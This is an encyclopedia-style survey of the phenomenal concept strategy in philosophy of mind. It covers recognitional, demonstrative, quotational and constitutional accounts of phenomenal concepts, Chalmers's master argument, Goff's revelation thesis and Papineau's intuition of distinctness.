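Brian Loar began the present debate in 1990 by proposing that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. Someone who has seen the same kind of bird several times might think "one of those again" without being able to name or describe it. Loar thought that people recognise their feelings in a similar way. A person introspects, finds a feeling familiar, and so thinks about the property that prompted the recognition. In Loar's view this is a property of the brain, although introspection doesn't present it as one. In Michael Tye's later causal version, a phenomenal concept refers, roughly, to the quality that normally causes people to apply the concept when they introspect.

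A phenomenal concept includes no description of its referent, so it contains nothing for a physical description to match. In *Phenomenal Concepts and Higher-Order Experiences*, Carruthers (2004) calls such concepts purely recognitional because they have no conceptual connections to physical concepts or to concepts of causal role.

But people recognise birds by their appearance, which another species could share. If they recognised pain by some further feature, the property dualism argument would apply, and the physicalist would have to say what that feature was. Loar therefore held that a phenomenal concept refers to its property directly. He rejected the principle that two conceptually independent concepts can pick out the same property only if at least one does so through a contingent feature of that property. The difference between the concepts might be purely psychological.

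Polcyn, in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, objects that Loar never explains why the two concepts should pick out the same thing. Loar could reply that he only needs to show that this is possible, since he is resisting an argument that pain cannot be a brain state. Any argument that pain is a brain state has to rely on evidence about the brain.

The causal version has a more serious problem. If the pain is one event and the application of the concept is another, someone could in principle apply the concept as if to a present pain when there was no pain, which Balog finds inconceivable. Recognition also seems insufficient, because someone wired to recognise another person's brain states would not thereby be thinking of those states in terms of how they feel. Tye added that the concept must play the right role in the thinker's mind, but nobody can specify that role a priori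 without using phenomenal language.

John Perry compares phenomenal concepts with indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "this", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. On his account, a phenomenal concept works like the phrase "this qualitative character", and refers to whatever character the thinker is attending to. This offers an explanation of why the deduction fails. A hiker with a complete map of a mountain can't work out from the map alone where she is. Likewise, a reader with a complete description of the brain can't work out from it which of the states described is *this* one.

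Papineau doubts that pointing is the right model. "This" refers to different things on different occasions, so people can't use it to build up information about one thing. Someone's concept of pain, however, refers to the same kind of feeling every time. Perry suggests that the identity of pain with C-fibre firing seems contingent because "this state" might have picked out something else. Papineau replies that when people think that pain might not have been C-fibre firing, they are thinking about pain, not about whatever state they are pointing at.

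Chalmers also objects that someone attending to a pain can coherently suppose that the character they are pointing to is different from the one it actually is. The word "this" does not settle what the character is like, but a phenomenal concept seems to. Levine made much the same complaint, comparing purely demonstrative concepts to arrows "shot blindly", which pick out whatever they strike. *Conceptualizing physical consciousness* (Tartaglia, 2013) quotes his remark with approval.

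### Separate faculties

Christopher Hill emphasized the conceptual roles of the two concepts, meaning the patterns of causes and effects of the thoughts that contain them. People apply the concept of C-fibre firing on the basis of observation and theory, but they apply the concept of pain to themselves just by attending to the pain. Thomas Nagel had suggested something similar in a 1974 footnote that distinguished the kind of imagination people use for experiences from the kind they use for physical things.

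Hill and Brian McLaughlin developed the idea in 1999 as a reply to Chalmers. To conceive of a zombie, a person uses one faculty to represent the brain and another to represent the absence of feeling. These faculties work independently, so the person can combine the results even if the brain state and the feeling are one. Hill and McLaughlin write that the two "would seem contingently related, even if they were necessarily one". To explain how a concept like pain refers, they say that experiences present themselves. Someone who classifies a present pain is justified in applying the concept by the pain itself, whereas someone who calls a liquid water is justified by an experience that is distinct from the water.

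Block holds that two concepts of a thing need not rely on different properties of it, and he gives an example from outside the philosophy of mind. Someone mistakenly comes to believe there are two men called Paderewski, and later forgets everything that seemed to distinguish them. The person now has two concepts of one man and associates exactly the same properties with both.

Chalmers objects that any two distinct concepts differ in conceptual role. If such a difference were enough to break the link between conceivability and possibility, the link would fail for every pair of distinct concepts, but Hill and McLaughlin want it to fail only for pairs that combine a phenomenal concept with a physical one. They can answer that few pairs of concepts depend on such different faculties. That would explain how we might be misled if pain were a brain state, but it gives us no reason to believe that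 we are misled.

### Quoting an experience

We can mention a word by putting it in quotation marks, which makes an expression that contains the word it refers to. In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), Papineau suggested that phenomenal concepts work similarly. On his account, they have the form "the experience: —", and the thinker fills the gap with a present experience or an imagined re-creation of one. Someone who knows all the physical facts about seeing red but has never seen it has nothing to put in the gap.

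Papineau later gave up this account, partly because of the word "experience" in the frame. If people form the general idea of an experience by noticing what pains, smells and colour sensations have in common, they must already be able to think about each of these phenomenally, and the account is circular. If they get the idea from everyday psychology instead, then part of what they mean by "experience" is something that affects behaviour. It would then be contradictory to suppose that a certain pain had no effects, but it doesn't seem to be.

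The account also rules out a thought that can be true. Someone who has seen red for the first time can later think, truly, "I am not now having that experience, or imagining it." If they could think about the experience only by having or imagining it, the thought would always be false.

Papineau now treats phenomenal concepts as a special use of the concepts involved in perception. When people see a bird, they store a sensory pattern, or template, which later sightings and acts of imagination reactivate. What the template refers to depends on the kind of information they are disposed to carry from one encounter to the next. If they expect a missing claw to be missing next time, they are thinking of an individual bird. If they carry over only facts such as what it eats, they are thinking of a species. If they carry over facts such as that it stops when they close their eyes and goes fuzzy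 when they are tired, they are using the template to think about the visual experience. They can also copy what they know about the experience into a non-sensory mental file, which lets them think about it without having or imagining it.

On this view, thinking phenomenally about an experience still normally involves a version of that experience, but that version is not what makes the thought refer to it. A word in some inner language would refer to the experience just as well if people used it to store the same information. Block worries that such concepts are no longer distinctively phenomenal. Papineau accepts this consequence and sees no harm in it. The view does imply that the close tie between pain and the concept of pain is merely a fact about how human minds happen to work.

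The constitutional account, which Balog and Block both defend, keeps that tie. When someone applies a phenomenal concept to a present experience, the experience is literally part of the thought, and the thought refers to that kind of experience because it contains an instance of it. With most concepts, what a thought is made of has no bearing on what it is about. A thought about atoms is made of atoms, as Balog points out, but that isn't why it refers to them. The physicalist therefore has to explain why phenomenal concepts are different. Balog looks for the explanation in their conceptual role, and compares them closely with quotation.

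This account explains why a person can't be wrong when they judge in this way that they are in pain, because the judgement has to contain a pain. It also gives Block an answer to the property dualism argument. The same feeling is part of both the pain and the way the person thinks about the pain. If the feeling is physical as part of the pain, it is still physical when the person uses it to think about the pain, so the physicalist doesn't need a further property.

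People also think about other people's pains and their own past ones, and those thoughts need not contain any pain. Balog treats these uses of the concept as dependent on uses in which the thought contains the experience. For example, to have the concept of a lemony taste, someone must be able to recognise the taste, when they experience it, as the one they had been attributing to others.

The constitutional account does not imply that experiences are physical, and Chalmers has a dualist version in which the concept contains a non-physical experience. But *Acquaintance and the Mind-Body Problem* (Balog 2012) argues that the account, if correct, would be a strategic victory for physicalism. It would explain our peculiar knowledge of our own experiences by how the mind is organised, without appealing to non-physical properties.

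### What someone learns about a pain

Suppose physicalism is true and pain is a certain pattern of neural firing, N. Nadia feels a pain, attends to it and thinks, "I have had this feeling before." According to the constitutional account, her pain is part of her thought, and her concept "this feeling" refers to the kind of feeling her pain is. That kind is N, so Nadia is thinking about N, though she doesn't think of it as neural.

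She has also read some neuroscience, which has given her another concept of N. This one specifies which cells are involved, how they fire and what sets them off, and she can use it when nothing hurts. So far she has no reason to connect the two concepts.

A neurologist then scans Nadia's brain and finds that N occurs whenever she reports the feeling and stops when the feeling stops. N also turns out to cause the wincing that she had attributed to the pain. Nadia concludes that this feeling is N. She had already thought about N under both concepts, so she hasn't discovered a further property, but she can now combine what she knew under each. She knew from experience that the feeling gets worse in the evening, and from her reading that a certain drug suppresses N. She can now infer that N increases in the evening and that the drug should relieve the feeling.

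Nadia could not have deduced from the neuroscience alone that the feeling was N. The everyday concept of salt has a description, but her concept has a sample of the feeling instead, and she can't work out from the sample what physical description to look for.

Even a complete account of her own brain would not show her that the feeling is N. The account would include the fact that N occurs as part of the process by which she thinks "this feeling". But a dualist could accept that fact and add that her thought also contains a non-physical feeling, which accompanies N and is what she is really thinking about. She could rule this out only if she already believed that the feeling is N. The scans don't rule it out either, so she still needs a reason to think that the feeling is N rather than something linked to N by a law.

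### Presence in the brain and presence to the mind

Levine thinks these accounts leave out what is most distinctive about people's knowledge of their own experience. When Nadia attends to her pain, she refers to it and also seems to grasp what it is like. Levine calls this kind of acquaintance substantive. Direct reference can't explain it, because a concept might refer directly to something without giving the thinker any information about it.

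The constitutional account does better here. According to Balog, having a pain reveals something essential about pain, namely what it is like. Since Nadia's thought contains her pain, having the thought also feels like something, which gives her a substantive grasp of what she is thinking about. Levine replies that the physical presence of a state in a thought does not explain its presence to the mind. Nadia's thought also contains sodium ions, for example, but she is not aware of them.

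Balog can say that pain differs from sodium because there is something it is like to be in pain. But if pain is N, a physicalist would be explaining Nadia's awareness by the fact that N feels like something, which is what seemed so hard to understand in the first place. Balog does not claim to explain that fact, and holds that nobody can close the explanatory gap and that a physicalist needs only to explain why it exists. That may be all a physicalist must do, but it weakens the claim that the account makes non-physical properties unnecessary, since a dualist can also start from the fact that pain feels like something. Chalmers develops a related worry into a dilemma for the whole strategy, arguing that no feature of phenomenal concepts can both have a physical explanation and explain our situation.

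### Do phenomenal concepts misrepresent experience?

All these accounts assume that someone can think of an experience by how it feels without thinking of it as non-physical. Tartaglia, himself a physicalist, denies this. He holds that phenomenal concepts are a legacy of dualism and misrepresent the states they refer to. He believes they add a mistake to our ordinary concepts of experience, and that physicalists should remove it. Similarly, a child who thinks that whales are fish can still think about whales, but has a mistake built into the concept. Tartaglia would go back to the 1950s physicalists U. T. Place, who called phenomenal properties "mythological", and Smart. They held that people think of a sensation as whatever goes on in them in certain typical circumstances.

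Tartaglia's opponents accept that pain is C-fibre firing. They also accept Kripke's point that there is no difference between pain and the way it appears in introspection. Tartaglia argues that these claims together make C-fibre firing an introspective appearance. But a scientist could say what C-fibre firing is without mentioning introspection, and Tartaglia thinks a physicalist must defer to science about what the firing essentially is. He concludes that phenomenal concepts misrepresent it as an appearance.

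Byrne (2016), in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent?*, replies that a scientific account of something need not mention everything essential to it. Some philosophers think that an animal could not have had different parents, yet a zoologist can say what the animal is without naming them. The comparison is imperfect, because a zoologist could find out who the parents were and say so in zoological terms. Byrne gives a better reply in a footnote, where he observes that Tartaglia infers what the *property* is from what the scientific *concept* represents. C-fibre firing may be an appearance even though the concept of C-fibre firing doesn't represent it as one. If the physicalist is right, science has already described the appearance in other terms.

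Another of Tartaglia's arguments starts from Block's Paderewski case. He thinks the person with two concepts of Paderewski is making a mistake, and that anyone who learned there was only one man would merge the concepts. If pain and N are one property, then having two unconnected concepts of it is likewise a kind of error, or at best "cognitive clutter". Byrne answers that someone who doesn't know that pain is N is ignorant, not mistaken. If they come to believe that pain and N are different, that belief is false, but it may be reasonable given their evidence, and neither concept need be at fault. In the Paderewski case too, it would be hard to say which of the two concepts misrepresents him.

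Byrne himself thinks that phenomenal concepts are metaphysically neutral and represent experiences neither as physical nor as non-physical. Philosophers took centuries to develop the distinction between the physical and the non-physical, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn it just by attending to a pain. Byrne's view seems plausible, although Philip Goff argues that phenomenal concepts reveal part of the nature of experience, and that a posteriori physicalism can't accommodate this.

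### Are there any phenomenal concepts?

In *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, Ball (2009) challenges an assumption that Tartaglia does not dispute. Defenders of phenomenal concepts usually hold that, in normal circumstances, a human being can have such a concept only after having the relevant experience. Ball denies that any concept meets this condition. Michael Tye, who had earlier used phenomenal concepts to defend physicalism, made a similar argument in a book published the same year, although Tartaglia reads him as concluding only that these concepts are less different from other concepts than people had supposed.

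Ball relies on examples from Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still believe that there were elms in the park. Burge imagined a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis occurs only in joints, so the man has misunderstood what it is, but his belief is still about arthritis. Ball concludes that having a concept requires only being able to use it in thought, which someone can do even if their *conception* of the thing, meaning their set of beliefs about it, is vague or inaccurate. People share their concepts with a community whose other members may know more.

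Ball holds that Mary can likewise have the same concepts of colour experience as everyone else while she is still in her black-and-white room. If so, physicalists can't say that she gains a new concept when she leaves. But Ball thinks they no longer need to, because Jackson's argument also fails. The argument requires that there be a thought Mary can't entertain in her room, and Ball argues that only a missing concept could explain that inability in a way that supports dualism.

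Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, replies that even if people get concepts of colour experience from their community, both Jackson's argument and the physicalist response to it can be kept with minor changes. Alter distinguishes having a concept from mastering it, so Mary might have the concept of seeing red while still in her room but master it only when she leaves. Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, rejects this and doubts that any appeal to mastery could work.

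In the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin's variation on Mary's story, Marianna leaves a colourless room and enters one with random, unlabelled splashes of paint on the walls. She attends to her experience of one splash and wonders whether this is what it is like to see red. Even if she already had the community's concept of seeing red, she is now also thinking about the experience by having it, which she could not do before. Ball points out that she could answer her question if she knew the physical facts about the paint. That seems right, but it doesn't show that she could have asked the question before she saw the paint.

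The phenomenal concept strategy depends on this second way of thinking, whether or not we call it a concept. Ball considers whether the thought Mary lacks in her room is indexical, and argues that this would not help the dualist, since an indexical can refer to something physical. A physicalist could agree, but would then have to answer Chalmers's objection to Perry that the word "this" does not settle what the experience is like.

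## Whether phenomenal concepts can themselves be explained physically

Chalmers argues that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can succeed. Physicalists who use the strategy claim that human beings have concepts with some special feature, such as containing the experiences they refer to. This feature must explain what people know about their experiences and why they can't deduce it from physics, and the physicalist must also explain the feature itself in physical terms. Without that explanation, a dualist can say that the feature comes from non-physical experience, and the physicalist has only replaced the puzzle about feelings with one about concepts of feelings.

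### The master argument

The objection, which Chalmers calls a master argument, concerns what he calls transparent explanation. Chemists explain liquid water in this way, because once one knows how the molecules behave, one can't conceive of there being no liquid. A causal explanation need not do this. Striking a match explains a fire, though one can easily conceive of the match being struck without a fire. The objection concerns transparent explanation because that is what seems to be missing between the brain and pain. It uses conceivability only to draw conclusions about explanation, so it does not assume that zombies are possible.

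If a physical duplicate of a human being could conceivably lack C, then the physical facts don't transparently explain C, for the same reason that they don't explain pain. Chalmers lets the physicalist avoid this result by describing phenomenal concepts neutrally, for example as concepts that people apply in introspection and that refer without a description. Even if a creature that feels nothing can't have concepts of its feelings, a zombie might have concepts that fit this neutral description.

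Now suppose that one can't conceive of a physical duplicate without C. In that case zombies have C too. But Chalmers argues that zombies don't share our epistemic situation, by which he means whether our beliefs are true, how well justified they are, and whether they amount to substantive knowledge. He compares a person with a zombie by pairing the beliefs they would express in the same words, even if the contents differ.

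Imagine that Mary has a zombie twin, who also leaves a black-and-white room and sees something red. Zombie Mary gains the ability to sort red things by sight, and perhaps she learns that she is in "this state", whatever it is. There seems to be nothing more for her to learn, because seeing red isn't like anything for her. Mary, however, learns what seeing red is like. Since both have C, C can't explain why Mary has this knowledge.

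If E is the claim that someone is in our epistemic situation, and *P* is again the complete microphysical truth, the argument is as follows:

1. One can conceive of *P* without E.
2. So one can conceive either of *P* without C or of C without E.
3. If one can conceive of *P* without C, then *P* does not explain C.
4. If one can conceive of C without E, then C does not explain E.
5. So either *P* does not explain C, or C does not explain E.

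The second line follows because C must either hold or fail in the situation conceived of in the first. The third and fourth lines rely on the link between conceivability and explanation. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker doubt that link because they think even ordinary truths about water don't follow a priori from physics. Chalmers disagrees about water. He adds that if physicalists could dismiss the gap between brains and phenomenal concepts this way, they could also dismiss the original gap without needing a theory of phenomenal concepts to explain it.

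### Quotation from the bottom up and from the top down

The quotational account, on which a phenomenal concept contains an experience much as quotation marks contain a word, illustrates the dilemma. If physicalism is true, Nadia's pain is a pattern of neural firing, N. Chalmers first approaches her concept as an engineer might, assuming nothing about feelings. The engineer builds a system that can embed N in a larger representation of the form "that state: N". The system might then know that it is in that state. But if the engineer replaced N with a different state, M, perhaps one made of silicon, that did the same job, nothing in the design suggests that the system would notice any difference in itself. Nadia knows what her pain is like, but the system seems to have no access to what N is like. Chalmers calls this sort of account "thin", meaning that it may have a physical explanation but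 doesn't explain enough.

One can instead put Nadia's pain into the quotation marks as something she feels. Replacing the pain with an itch would then change what she knows about herself, as it should. However, this account assumes that Nadia feels something and that feeling it lets her know what it is like, and neither has a physical explanation. Chalmers calls such an account "thick" and accepts one himself, since a dualist can treat people's acquaintance with their experiences as basic.

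He sorts the other accounts in the same way. Hill and McLaughlin's appeal to separate faculties is thin. It may explain why nobody can infer from facts about neurons that someone is in pain, but the same would be true of a zombie's beliefs. Loar's account is thick, because he assumes that experiences present themselves directly and doesn't say how a neural state could do so.

The engineer's test is less decisive than it appears. If pain is N itself, and not just whatever does N's job, replacing N with M changes how Nadia feels. The engineer would miss the change because the design doesn't describe anything in terms of feelings, and a posteriori physicalists already accept that feelings can't be deduced from such a description. But the design still doesn't explain why a system built to it would know what N is like.

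### Papineau accepts both options

Papineau accepts both sides of the dilemma and denies that either is a problem. A phenomenal concept normally uses an experience, and people can think of that experience either by how it feels or in physical terms, so they can think of the concept in either way too. They can conceive of a physical duplicate who lacks the concept if they think of it phenomenally, but not if they think of it in physical or functional terms. Papineau argues that because it is the same concept in both cases, what it explains and what explains it can't depend on how people think about it.

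Someone who thinks of a phenomenal concept phenomenally will find a gap between it and the brain. Papineau explains this gap as he explained the original one, by the features of the further phenomenal concept the person is using. Chalmers objects that such explanations are either circular or part of an endless series, and that they don't make the gap less troubling unless they eventually rest on something physical. Papineau replies that he can repeat the explanation at the next level, and adds, "I am happy to go on as long as he is." He suspects that Chalmers has in mind physicalists who posit a special power of acquaintance, and he agrees that they are in trouble. Repeating the explanation does no harm if it is a good one, but at every level Papineau assumes that something people think of phenomenally can be a physical state, which is what the dualist doubted about pain.

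Papineau also argues that a purely functional description of phenomenal concepts explains our epistemic situation, because everything he has said about human beings would also be true of zombies. Zombie Mary would have to leave her room to get her new concept, and she would then learn something that isn't merely indexical, namely that seeing red is *that* experience. Chalmers replies that when people conceive of a zombie, they conceive of a creature with no inner life to know about, not one with a different inner life that it knows equally well. Papineau can accept that this is what people conceive of. He holds that zombies are impossible, so in conceiving of them we misrepresent our own relation to consciousness, and the physical account doesn't have to fit that misrepresentation.

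Papineau can't say the same about silicon zombies, which work just as we do but are made of different materials. If consciousness depends on what brains are made of, such creatures could really exist and feel nothing. Papineau is inclined to think that consciousness is functional, which would make silicon zombies impossible, but he considers the alternative for the sake of argument. The creatures' concepts would then refer to silicon states, which he calls "schmonscious". He accepts that these concepts would relate the creatures to their states just as ours relate us to our experiences. The creatures could also point out that we lack something they have.

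This is consistent, but it implies that a person in agony has no special kind of access to the agony that an unfeeling duplicate lacks to its silicon states. Chalmers thinks the person obviously does have such access. Papineau thinks that only someone who already believes in a special non-physical property has a reason to say so.

### Can a zombie know as much as we do?

In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet defend the view that zombies share our epistemic situation. They say a phenomenal concept can be described first-personally, as a concept like the one I am now using to think about *this* feeling, or third-personally, as a purely recognitional concept that people apply to certain perceptual states. Zombies lack concepts that fit the first description but have concepts that fit the second, and Carruthers and Veillet think this is enough to explain our epistemic situation.

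Carruthers and Veillet compare Chalmers and his zombie twin with Oscar, who lives on Earth, and Twin Oscar, who lives on a planet with XYZ in its rivers and seas. Each Oscar says "Water is refreshing", and each is right, though Oscar is talking about H2O and Twin Oscar about XYZ. Neither knows more than the other. Similarly, when the zombie says "I am phenomenally conscious", it may be correctly ascribing to itself a "schmenomenal" state, which has the same physical and functional properties as an experience but no feeling. On this view, Mary and Zombie Mary learn the same amount, but about different things. They add that zombies are still badly off, because what zombies know about isn't a feeling.

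Carruthers and Veillet consider the objection that a zombie seems to have worse grounds for its belief than we have for ours. Water and XYZ look and taste the same to the two Oscars, but a person is aware of a pain through how it feels, and a zombie isn't aware of anything in that way. They reply that if being in our epistemic situation requires having feelings, then Chalmers is asking the physicalist to explain consciousness itself. The phenomenal concept strategy was only supposed to explain why zombies are conceivable, why there is an explanatory gap, and similar facts.

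Carruthers and Veillet imagine a zombie conceiving of a zombie of its own. Because the first zombie's phenomenal concepts have no a priori links to its physical concepts, it can suppose that a creature might be physically just like it yet lack "this type of state". It will also believe that no amount of neuroscience could explain such states, and that the phenomenal concept strategy leaves out something crucial about its own case. Its reasons for thinking this can't include any feelings, because it has none. Carruthers and Veillet conclude that we have no reason to appeal to feelings when explaining how Chalmers can conceive of zombies.

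This "zombie-zombie argument" works against anyone who thinks that only a creature with non-physical experiences would find zombies conceivable. But Chalmers already accepts that a physical theory might explain why people have beliefs about consciousness and can't infer them from their physical beliefs. He argues that dualists start from the stronger claims that Mary gains *knowledge* and that people really have the states they conceive of zombies lacking. A physical account of the corresponding beliefs in zombies doesn't reconcile that knowledge with physicalism. Carruthers and Veillet think he is wrong to suppose that the zombies' beliefs are false or less well justified, so the dispute is again about what to say of a creature that has no feelings but sincerely reports having them.

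### Does the argument assume what physicalists deny?

Balog (*In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, 2012) concedes more than the other physicalists do. Balog agrees that a physical or neutral description of phenomenal concepts can't explain what Mary learns, because it leaves out what it is like to have the experience that the concept contains. Balog also agrees that C, described in this way, has no transparent physical explanation.

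On the physicalist view, however, C in phenomenal terms and C in physical terms are two descriptions of one fact. The physical truth explains this fact under its physical description, and the fact under its phenomenal description explains our knowledge. We can't follow the explanation all the way from physics to Mary's knowledge because the description changes partway. Concluding that physicalism is false would require assuming that a gap in explanation always indicates a gap in reality. Physicalists devised the phenomenal concept strategy to undermine it, so Balog charges that relying on that assumption here begs the question.

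Chalmers can reply that he meant this argument only to show that the phenomenal concept strategy gives a posteriori physicalism no support, not to refute a posteriori physicalism itself. He thinks the most reasonable response for an a posteriori physicalist is to accept an explanatory gap between the brain and phenomenal concepts. But the strategy gives the physicalist no reason to think that explanatory gaps are harmless, and a physicalist who has independent reasons to think so doesn't need the strategy.

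Balog answers that the strategy not only denies the dualist's principle but also offers a physicalist explanation of why the gaps would arise even in a purely physical world, and so of how the principle could be false despite its appeal. Dualists regard such a world as inconceivable, but only because they accept the principle. Balog calls the result a stalemate, as with the zombie argument itself. The strategy seems to make physicalism coherent without making it more likely, since the middle of Balog's chain is an identity between something felt and something physical, and a person who doubts that pain is N will doubt this identity too.

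Malatesti's *Thinking about Phenomenal Concepts* also argues that the master argument does not advance the debate. Balog thinks that neither a priori argument nor experiments can settle the matter, and that philosophers will have to compare the simplicity and explanatory power of the two views as a whole.

### Opaque concepts and what pain is

A concept is transparent if having it puts a person in a position to know a priori what its referent essentially is. A concept is opaque if it reveals nothing about what its referent essentially is. In *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, Goff illustrates the difference with a game in which he has to guess his friend David's favourite property. The phrase "David's favourite property" picks out the right property, but Goff can't learn from it what it is for something to have that property. When David says that the property is sphericity, Goff knows what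 it is, because he knows that a thing is spherical if all the points on its surface are the same distance from its centre.

If pain is a neural state, then the phenomenal concept of pain seems to reveal nothing about what pain is, because nobody learns about neurons by feeling pain. Goff calls such concepts opaque, and argues in *A posteriori physicalists get our phenomenal concepts wrong* that treating phenomenal concepts as opaque is as far from common sense as the analytic functionalism of Lewis and Armstrong. A posteriori physicalists allow that people can think of pain by how it feels, but they have to add that doing so reveals nothing of what it is to feel pain. Goff relies only on the claim that phenomenal concepts are not opaque, whereas Chalmers relies on a principle about all concepts.

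This claim rests on the thesis of revelation, that a normal person can come to know the real nature of an experience's phenomenal quality by attending to it. By the "real nature" of pain, Goff means what it is for someone to be in pain. The thesis doesn't imply that attending to a pain reveals how many pains there are in the world, or every necessary truth about pain. For example, pain is necessarily such that 100 × 127 = 12,700, but Goff doesn't expect anyone to learn this by attending to pain.

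The argument against physicalism is that if attending to pain reveals its real nature, and that nature is physical, then attending to pain should reveal something physical. It doesn't, so pain's nature isn't physical. Goff exempts views on which the hidden nature of matter is itself experiential, because on those views feeling a pain could reveal the nature of the brain state.

Revelation needs support, since a physicalist can deny it. Goff says it seems true and helps explain two facts. One is that people can be certain of some of their experiences. Someone who has just lost a leg can be certain of being in agony, whereas a person looking at a laptop can't entirely rule out a hallucination. The other is that people know a priori how some experiences resemble each other. For instance, nobody can conceive of the experience of red being more like that of green than like that of orange.

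Goff argues that no physicalist account explains both how we can be certain about our experiences and how we know what they resemble. On one account, a judgement about agony contains the agony, so the judgement can't be false. Goff doubts that this is enough to justify certainty, but he grants it for the sake of argument. He objects that such a concept still refers to the experience without describing it, so it wouldn't tell anyone what the experience resembles. Robert Schroer's account explains resemblance better, because it says the concept of an orange experience describes it as partly reddish and partly yellowish. But a person applying that concept relies on a brain mechanism to classify the experience correctly, and the mechanism can fail, so the account doesn't explain certainty.

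A defender of the constitutional account might say that the mind compares the experiences themselves and can't represent them in any other order. That would explain why we can't imagine red being closer to green, but Goff could fairly ask why this inability should count as knowing that red isn't closer to green.

### Physicalist replies to revelation

Balog distinguishes two senses in which having a pain might reveal its nature. Having a pain reveals what the pain is like, and if physicalism is true, this is the very property that neuroscientists describe. But it doesn't reveal that the property is physical. Balog therefore suggests that physicalists should say that the pain is present in the thought, not that people grasp its essence. This keeps much of what is attractive about revelation but gives up the claim Goff needs, that having a pain reveals its essence.

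Papineau has an explanation for why people might wrongly think they know the essence of pain. The phenomenal concept of pain seems as though it would refer to pain however the facts turned out, and dualists take this as a sign that we know pain's essence. Papineau replies that if we think about pain by using a version of it, we will find it hard to imagine the same concept referring to anything else, whether or not we know pain's essence.

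A physicalist could also accept revelation and hold that there are two conceptually unconnected ways of knowing one nature. Feeling a pain would reveal its whole nature, and so would a finished neuroscience, though nobody could deduce either description from the other. Nic Damnjanovic has defended a view of this kind, which Goff calls dual revelation. Goff finds it hard to make sense of, because we know what it is for something to be a sphere, and there seems to be no second, unrelated way of knowing it. He also worries that the view would let people defend belief in almost anything. Someone who wanted to believe in a guardian angel could identify the angel with their bedspread, and insist that the bedspread's scientific nature and the angel's loving nature were one nature understood in two ways.

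The comparison makes the physicalist's position look more arbitrary than it is. Pain and N might occur together, have the same causes and both lead to wincing, which would be some reason to identify them, but nothing a bedspread does is evidence that it loves anyone. Goff also complains that even a being who completely understood pain and neurons would be surprised to find that it couldn't create one without the other, and this is harder to answer.

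Trogdon argues in *Revelation and Physicalism* that the direct argument from revelation against physicalism fails, but that revelation may still undermine the phenomenal concept strategy. If so, those who accept revelation could remain physicalists but lose their best-known explanation of the gap.

Yetter-Chappell's *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism* argues against a posteriori physicalism by describing a possible agent who has full general physical knowledge and phenomenal concepts, and who is wired to work out immediately which physical truths go with which phenomenal ones. Yetter-Chappell argues that the agent's knowledge is a priori, and therefore that an ideal reasoner would find no gap between the physical and phenomenal truths. This would undermine both a posteriori physicalism and the first premise of the zombie argument. A dualist will ask why the agent's conclusions count as knowledge,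 since one could presumably wire another agent to draw different conclusions with equal confidence.

Goff first aimed his objection at a different group of physicalists. Botin (2023), in *Russellian Physicalists get our phenomenal concepts wrong*, raises a similar objection to Russellian monists who deny that consciousness is fundamental. They think that the hidden nature of matter gives rise to experience but is not itself experience. If feeling a pain reveals the pain's whole nature, it is hard to see why it doesn't reveal this hidden nature too.

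## Why mind and brain still seem distinct

Someone can accept every argument for physicalism and still find it hard to believe that a pain is nothing but neurons firing. Papineau says this of himself and thinks it is true of everyone. He describes identities between mind and brain as "almost impossible to believe", even for people who know the evidence. He calls the conviction that these identities must be false the intuition of distinctness.

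He also thinks this disbelief produces the feeling of an explanatory gap. Someone who fully believed that pain was a certain neural firing would see no point in asking why the firing comes with pain, since a thing cannot occur without itself. People ask because they still think of pain and the firing as two things and want to know how one produces the other.

### Cary Grant and Archie Leach

Philosophers usually explain the gap by saying that nobody can derive facts about experience from physics. Papineau objects that nobody can derive "Cary Grant is Archie Leach" from physics either. The actor Cary Grant was born Archie Leach, but neither name seems to come with a description that a perfect reasoner could match with the physical facts. People learn the identity from ordinary evidence, such as Grant and Leach always being in the same place at the same time. Once they learn it, they don't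 wonder why Archie Leach gives rise to Cary Grant.

Some dualists reply that names have descriptive content, so an ideal reasoner could derive the identity. That may be right, but it doesn't help much with the psychological question. Film fans aren't puzzled by the identity, even though they accept it without deriving it or having any opinion on whether someone else could.

In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* (2011), Papineau also argues that a derivation wouldn't explain the identity itself. One can ask why Samuel Clemens used the name Mark Twain, but not why he was the same man as Mark Twain. We don't need a derivation to explain why damage causes pain either, because anyone who has identified pain with a neural firing on ordinary evidence can point to what causes the firing. A dualist will say that this leaves out why the firing feels as it does. Papineau answers that there is a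 further fact to explain only if the feeling and the firing are two things, which won't persuade anyone who thinks they are.

*Explaining the gap intuition* (2012) observes that people still feel a gap even when someone works out a notion of consciousness on which physical truths entail truths about consciousness. This seems to favour Papineau. However, a defender of the usual explanation can answer that the new notion is about something else, and that consciousness in the old sense is as hard as ever to derive from physical truths.

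Papineau's best evidence for the intuition is how physicalists react to zombies. People who know that Marilyn Monroe and Norma Jeane Baker were the same woman are baffled when asked whether Monroe could have existed without Baker. But even physicalists are inclined to say that the firing could occur without the pain, until they remember that their theory rules it out. Papineau concludes that they don't fully believe the theory. He also notes that many physicalists say the brain "generates" or "gives rise to" consciousness, although nobody says that NaCl gives rise to salt.

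Sundström (2007), in *Is the Mystery an Illusion?*, distinguishes two ways physicalists can explain this puzzlement. One is that we may lack the concepts needed to understand how physicalism could be true. Nagel compares our position to that of an early Greek philosopher who hears that matter is energy. The other, which Papineau holds, is that we may already have all the concepts we need, but something about them confuses us.

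### The antipathetic fallacy

When people think about a pain by how it feels, they usually either have the pain or imagine a faint copy of it. Nothing like this happens when they think about neurons. So when someone considers the claim that pain is a neural firing, only the thought of pain comes with any of the feeling. The thought of neural firing seems to leave the pain out, so people are tempted to conclude that it must be about something else.

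Papineau calls this inference the antipathetic fallacy, after the "pathetic fallacy", John Ruskin's term for attributing feelings to inanimate things. Papineau means the opposite mistake of refusing to recognise feelings in something that has them, the brain. The thought about neurons does leave the pain out, in the sense that thinking it doesn't hurt, but it can still refer to the pain, just as the word "garlic" refers to garlic without smelling of it. Loar and Tye have given similar explanations.

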